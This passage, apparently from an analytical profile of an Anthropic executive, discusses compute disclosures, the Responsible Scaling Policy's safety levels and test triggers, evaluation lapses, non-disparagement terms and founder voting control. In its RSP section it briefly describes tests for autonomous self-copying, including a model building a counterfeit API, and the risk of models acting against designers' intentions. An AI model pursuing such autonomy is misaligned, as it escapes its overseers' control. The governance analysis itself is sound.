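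In April 2026, Anthropic recruited Eric Boyd from Microsoft as head of infrastructure, a role on Patil's side of this division. *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft Azure AI Executive Eric Boyd as Infrastructure Chief* (Waters, 2026) reported that Boyd had led the engineering of the systems that hosted Anthropic's models on Microsoft's cloud. Patil announced the appointment and said that Boyd would build infrastructure for both research and products, according to Fierce Network's *Anthropic snags Microsoft exec as new infrastructure chief*.

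Boyd's job overlaps with McCandlish's in one way, since pretraining needs the machines that the infrastructure team supplies. Nothing in the reports suggests that Boyd took over any decisions about training. McCandlish was still chief architect in December, when he and Kaplan made an unusual disclosure about how Anthropic trains its models.

### What drove the gains in Claude

In the article with Anthropic's loss curve, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Algorithmic improvements are better training methods that get more out of the same number of operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

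McCandlish gave the same figure on X. He added that many of the models had used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, summarised his explanation that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less.

10²⁶ operations is about 800 times what Anthropic's largest model in 2021 took to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. This makes the disclosure more informative, because a limit on pretraining alone would have allowed a great deal of computation afterwards.

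In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov revised his published estimates of the compute behind Claude. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 650 billion parameters for each token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. His revised guess of 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives about 7 × 10²⁵, roughly a quarter as much. These are still guesses, and other combinations would fit under the limit equally well.

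Nesov also pointed out that "most" allows exceptions. Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶ operations without making the statement false. If so, compute may have contributed more to the strongest models than the headline figure suggests.

Researchers combine the two sources of progress in a measure called effective compute. If a new training method reaches a given loss with a third of the operations the old one needed, a run of 10²⁶ operations with the new method is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ with the old. Nesov estimated that the improvements of 2026 gave about a threefold gain of this kind. With such a gain, a developer could train an equally good model with a third of the compute, or a better one with the same compute.

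Compute still matters if Kaplan's claim is right. He called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* calculates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate about 90 times the $433 million it spent in all of 2023. That total includes the cost of serving Claude to customers, so it doesn't show how much went to research. But Anthropic could well need far more chips overall while keeping most of its individual training runs below 10²⁶ operations.

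It is also unclear how much of the progress came from data, which was the larger source of gains in Patel and Han's experiments on small models. Kaplan's account agrees with theirs if "algorithmic progress" includes choosing and preparing text, but is harder to reconcile with theirs if the term covers only the design and training of the model.

The gains seem to have continued after Anthropic's latest release. Kaplan's charts include three models from August, September and November 2026 that the company had not released. According to 机器之心, the November model had a much lower pretraining loss than earlier ones and, on a combined measure of capability, scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model then on sale.

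McCandlish was responsible for pretraining throughout this period, so some of these improvements came from work under his direction. Neither his post nor Kaplan's article is reported to have credited him with any particular improvement, and reinforcement learning after pretraining also accounts for part of the models' abilities, so the gains are best credited to Anthropic as a company.

Other people on LessWrong cared about the disclosure mainly because of its implications for regulation. backslashN argued that it was bad news for proposed international agreements to slow AI development by monitoring large clusters of chips, because if a frontier model takes less compute than governments assumed, a smaller group could train one on unmonitored machines. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require. He estimated that matching the first version of Fable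 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the new methods.

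## Formal powers: Responsible Scaling Officer and voting founder

Anthropic had tied its safety testing to compute three years before that debate. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023), and McCandlish was the executive responsible for carrying it out over the following year.

The policy covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic defined as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Its examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic expected such harm to come from people misusing a model, for instance to make biological weapons, or from a model acting on its own against its designers' intentions. Anthropic addressed bias, misinformation and privacy elsewhere.

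### The safety levels

Version 1.0 sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copied from the US government's levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic had to do |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could plausibly lead to catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess | Nothing |
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Guard against opportunistic thieves, train the model to refuse harmful requests, and test for ASL-3 abilities |
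| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of copying itself without help | Make theft unlikely by criminals and expensive for states; release the model only if experts fail to get seriously dangerous help from it |
| ASL-4 | Left undefined in 2023 | Define the level before training an ASL-3 model |

A model counted as ASL-3 if it had one of these abilities or could gain one through further training that cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Anthropic chose this test because a thief could cheaply train a stolen model to stop refusing requests. Good behaviour therefore did not exempt a model from ASL-3, although it was a factor in whether Anthropic could release an ASL-3 model.

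Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever its models advanced faster than the safeguards for their level. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

### When a model had to be tested again

The policy required Anthropic to test a model for the next level's abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training. Effective compute also counts the gains from better methods, and Anthropic estimated it from measures such as loss. The policy links to the 2020 scaling-law paper that McCandlish and Kaplan led.

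Suppose the last model tested took 10²⁵ operations, and a new method reaches the same loss with half as many. After 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a run using the new method has reached 4 × 10²⁵ in effective compute, and a test is due. Someone counting only raw operations would wait until 4 × 10²⁵ operations. The next test comes at 16 × 10²⁵ in effective compute, or 8 × 10²⁵ actual operations.

A model could still become dangerous between two tests, so Anthropic aimed to make its tests trigger early, at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. If the model in the example only just avoids triggering the test at 4 × 10²⁵, it would become dangerous at about 24 × 10²⁵. The next test takes place before then, at 16 × 10²⁵, and effective compute can grow by about another 50% while the testers work.

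The factor of six is the weak point. The 2020 compute law predicts that a fourfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 7%, which is easy to track, but nobody had a comparable law for the ability to help build a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that performance might not rise steadily during training. Anthropic also required a test every three months, because better fine-tuning and tools can make a finished model more capable.

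If a test triggered and the next level's security was not ready, Anthropic had to stop training and study the risk. If it judged the test too cautious, it could write a new one, but had to amend the policy before resuming training. If the model had already reached the next level, Anthropic would lock down access to its weights (parameters), and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would consider deleting them.

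### What the officer could decide

Version 1.0 created the office of Responsible Scaling Officer but did not name McCandlish or anyone else. The officer was to be a member of staff who ensured that Anthropic carried out its commitments properly. Every quarter, the officer had to report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), noting any deficiencies, and had to report serious failures sooner. The LTBT's trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic, help choose the board.

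These are duties to supervise and report. The description does not include the power to halt a training run, approve a release or change the policy. Changing the policy required a board vote after consulting the trust. Anthropic also did not specify who would judge whether a test had been too cautious. McCandlish may well have had a say in that as chief technology officer, but the title of Responsible Scaling Officer did not give him one.

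McCandlish's two jobs conflicted because he led pretraining and also reported on limits that applied to his own team's work. He was unusually well placed to know when a run had reached the next fourfold step, and the quarterly reports went to people outside his team. But a board has a weaker check when it relies on the head of training, rather than an independent officer, to report lapses in training.

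Before adopting the policy, Anthropic had tested a model similar to Claude 2 for biological risks and, with the Alignment Research Center, for the ability to act autonomously. The model fell below ASL-3 on both sets of tests. The largest assessment during McCandlish's early months in the post was of Claude 3, released in March 2024. The threshold for autonomy was success on half of a set of five tasks, and Claude 3 failed at least three. It made some progress on others and completed a simplified version of one, which involved setting up a counterfeit of Anthropic's programming interface. Anthropic kept the model at ASL-2.

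### The first-year lapses and the handover

In October 2024 Anthropic published a new version of the policy and disclosed where it had fallen short of the first. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder tests. In some evaluations, it might also have got slightly better results from the model by using standard techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or taking the best of several answers.

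Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk, and that its models were still far enough from the thresholds. The early trigger left room for small errors of this kind. Anthropic said it had used the three extra days to improve the tests. The missed techniques matter more than the delay, because a test for dangerous abilities is only reassuring if the testers have tried hard to bring those abilities out, and version 1.0 had committed Anthropic to using close to its best methods.

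Kaplan succeeded McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer at the same time. Anthropic credited McCandlish with overseeing the policy's initial implementation and said he would continue as chief technology officer. It also advertised for a head of responsible scaling to coordinate the teams involved, which suggests that the work had become too much for an executive to do alongside another job.

Kaplan took over a stronger version of the office. Under the new version, staff compile a report arguing that a model is still safely below the next threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision on that argument and on any questions about release, an authority McCandlish did not have in the role. If they decide to go ahead, they send their decision and the evidence to the board and the trust.

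### Objections to the policy

Critics had doubted from the start that version 1.0 would bind Anthropic. The company could decide after the fact that a test had been too cautious, and it could also amend the policy, so a pause was compulsory only until the board voted to change the rules. The requirement to amend the policy before resuming training partly addresses this concern, because Anthropic would have had to loosen the rule in public, though it would not have needed permission from anyone outside the company.

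The October 2024 version drew a sharper complaint from one critic, who argued that the decision to add safeguards now depended on the personal judgement of Dario Amodei and Kaplan, and that a chief executive has a strong incentive to release models. Another reader of the policy replied that the two men only approve or reject a case that staff have already made, and that version 1.0 had not fixed its tests in advance either. The critic withdrew those parts of the complaint but maintained that the triggers had become vaguer. For example, success on half of the autonomy tasks led to ASL-3 in the first version, while a similar ability in the second only prompted further evaluation and faster preparation of safeguards.

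This last objection seems right. The reply shows that the executives could not simply overrule their staff, but a numerical threshold is easier for outsiders to check than a written argument.

Version 3, issued in February 2026, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped the general promise to stop training whenever safeguards fell behind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, saw the same attitude in the company's stock market filing and concluded that Anthropic would not slow frontier model development on its own.

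### The non-disparagement agreements

McCandlish also responded on Anthropic's behalf in a dispute about whether former employees could criticise it. In mid-2024 OpenAI was being criticised for threatening departing staff with the loss of their vested equity unless they agreed not to disparage the company. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign similar agreements and keep them secret.

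McCandlish replied that Anthropic had never tied such agreements to vested equity. But he conceded that it had routinely put non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Some of the wording, he acknowledged, had left it unclear whether people could reveal the terms. He said the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and the company had begun removing the terms in June. He added that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people raising safety concerns.

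The reply confirmed much of what Habryka had alleged but rejected the comparison with OpenAI on its most damaging point. As worded, the promise not to enforce covered only safety concerns, so former employees with other criticisms had less protection. It is not always obvious whether a complaint about management is also about safety.

### The founders' vote

McCandlish gained a different kind of power when Anthropic became a public company on 19 November 2026. In its registration statement, Anthropic divided its votes among five classes of shares:

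| Holder | Class | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC, whose members are the seven co-founders | F, a single share | 50.1% of the general vote |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | T | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| Public investors | A | One vote per share |
| Mainly strategic business partners | N | None, except where the law requires it |
| Employees other than the co-founders | E | Certain limited matters |

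The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the trust does not choose. Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that selling more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1%. The trust's power is separate, so it cannot meaningfully be added to that percentage.

The trust elects four of the seven directors. The general vote fills the other three seats, which were to go to Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and someone not yet named, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of a Reuters report. The founders now also control the third of these seats, which, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), investors holding preferred shares filled before the listing.

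Ben Mann has worked at Anthropic since its founding, and the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder, but he does not belong to the Founder LLC. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that he has no say in the founders' vote.

### What one founder can do

A majority of the seven decides how to cast the Class F share, so any four can control it, as Wise (2026) noted in *Anthropic IPO Live*. McCandlish cannot cast it alone or veto what four others want. His vote is decisive only when the other six split three to three. If each of them voted by tossing a coin, that would happen in 20 of the 64 possible outcomes, or about 31% of the time. The seven have worked together for years and will agree far more often than they would by chance, so the true figure is probably much lower.

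If the founders cannot form a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Outside investors therefore decide the outcome of a deadlock, so the founders have good reason to agree first.

A founder can lose membership by leaving Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. But each founder can also name successors in a confidential, ranked list, so McCandlish could still influence who votes after he leaves the company. The special share begins to expire only when two or fewer founders or successors remain. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

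These powers do not give McCandlish a seat on the board or on its safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The founders also cannot use their general vote to choose or dismiss the trust's directors. McCandlish's job as chief architect probably matters more than his vote in day-to-day decisions about training.

### The case for and against

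Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that ordinary shareholders might push it to put profit ahead of safety. It described the seven as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", and cited its decisions to restrict access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and not to build image and video generators. The Mythos decision is better evidence, because Anthropic said that avoiding image and video also saved compute for its research, which serves its business as well as its safety work. Sharing the vote among seven people at least prevents any one of them from controlling the company the way Elon Musk can control SpaceX.

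Wise considered seven people a worryingly small group and noted that public shareholders cannot outvote them. Anthropic warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions against their financial interests. Because of the trust's power over the board, the listing rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company", which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee.

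The greater difficulty is that the founders' vote protects Anthropic from its investors but not from its founders, all of whom have senior jobs there. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) compared the arrangement with OpenAI's in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman and took him back four days later under pressure from employees and investors. Investors would have less leverage in such a dispute at Anthropic, but a board that tried to restrain the founders would face them both as managers and as the largest voting bloc.

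The trust is supposed to provide that restraint, and its record is mixed. In late 2024, critics complained that it had appointed only one director when it was entitled to three, and that none of its remaining trustees had technical expertise in AI. By October 2026 it had filled three of its four seats. Mowshowitz still saw it as a body for good corporate governance, with little specific to AI safety, and he read the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule it. Before the listing, loops had found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let shareholders overrule the trust without its consent, but the trust agreement is not public. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can restrain the founders only while too few employees side with them to overrule it.

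The founders have personal financial reasons to resist a costly pause. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, extra votes let them keep control with small holdings. At the offer price, the seven together owned about 9% of the company but cast a majority of the general vote. They have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, which would leave McCandlish with about $4 billion. The pledge weakens their incentive to favour the share price but doesn't remove it, particularly because the value of the gift also depends on that price.
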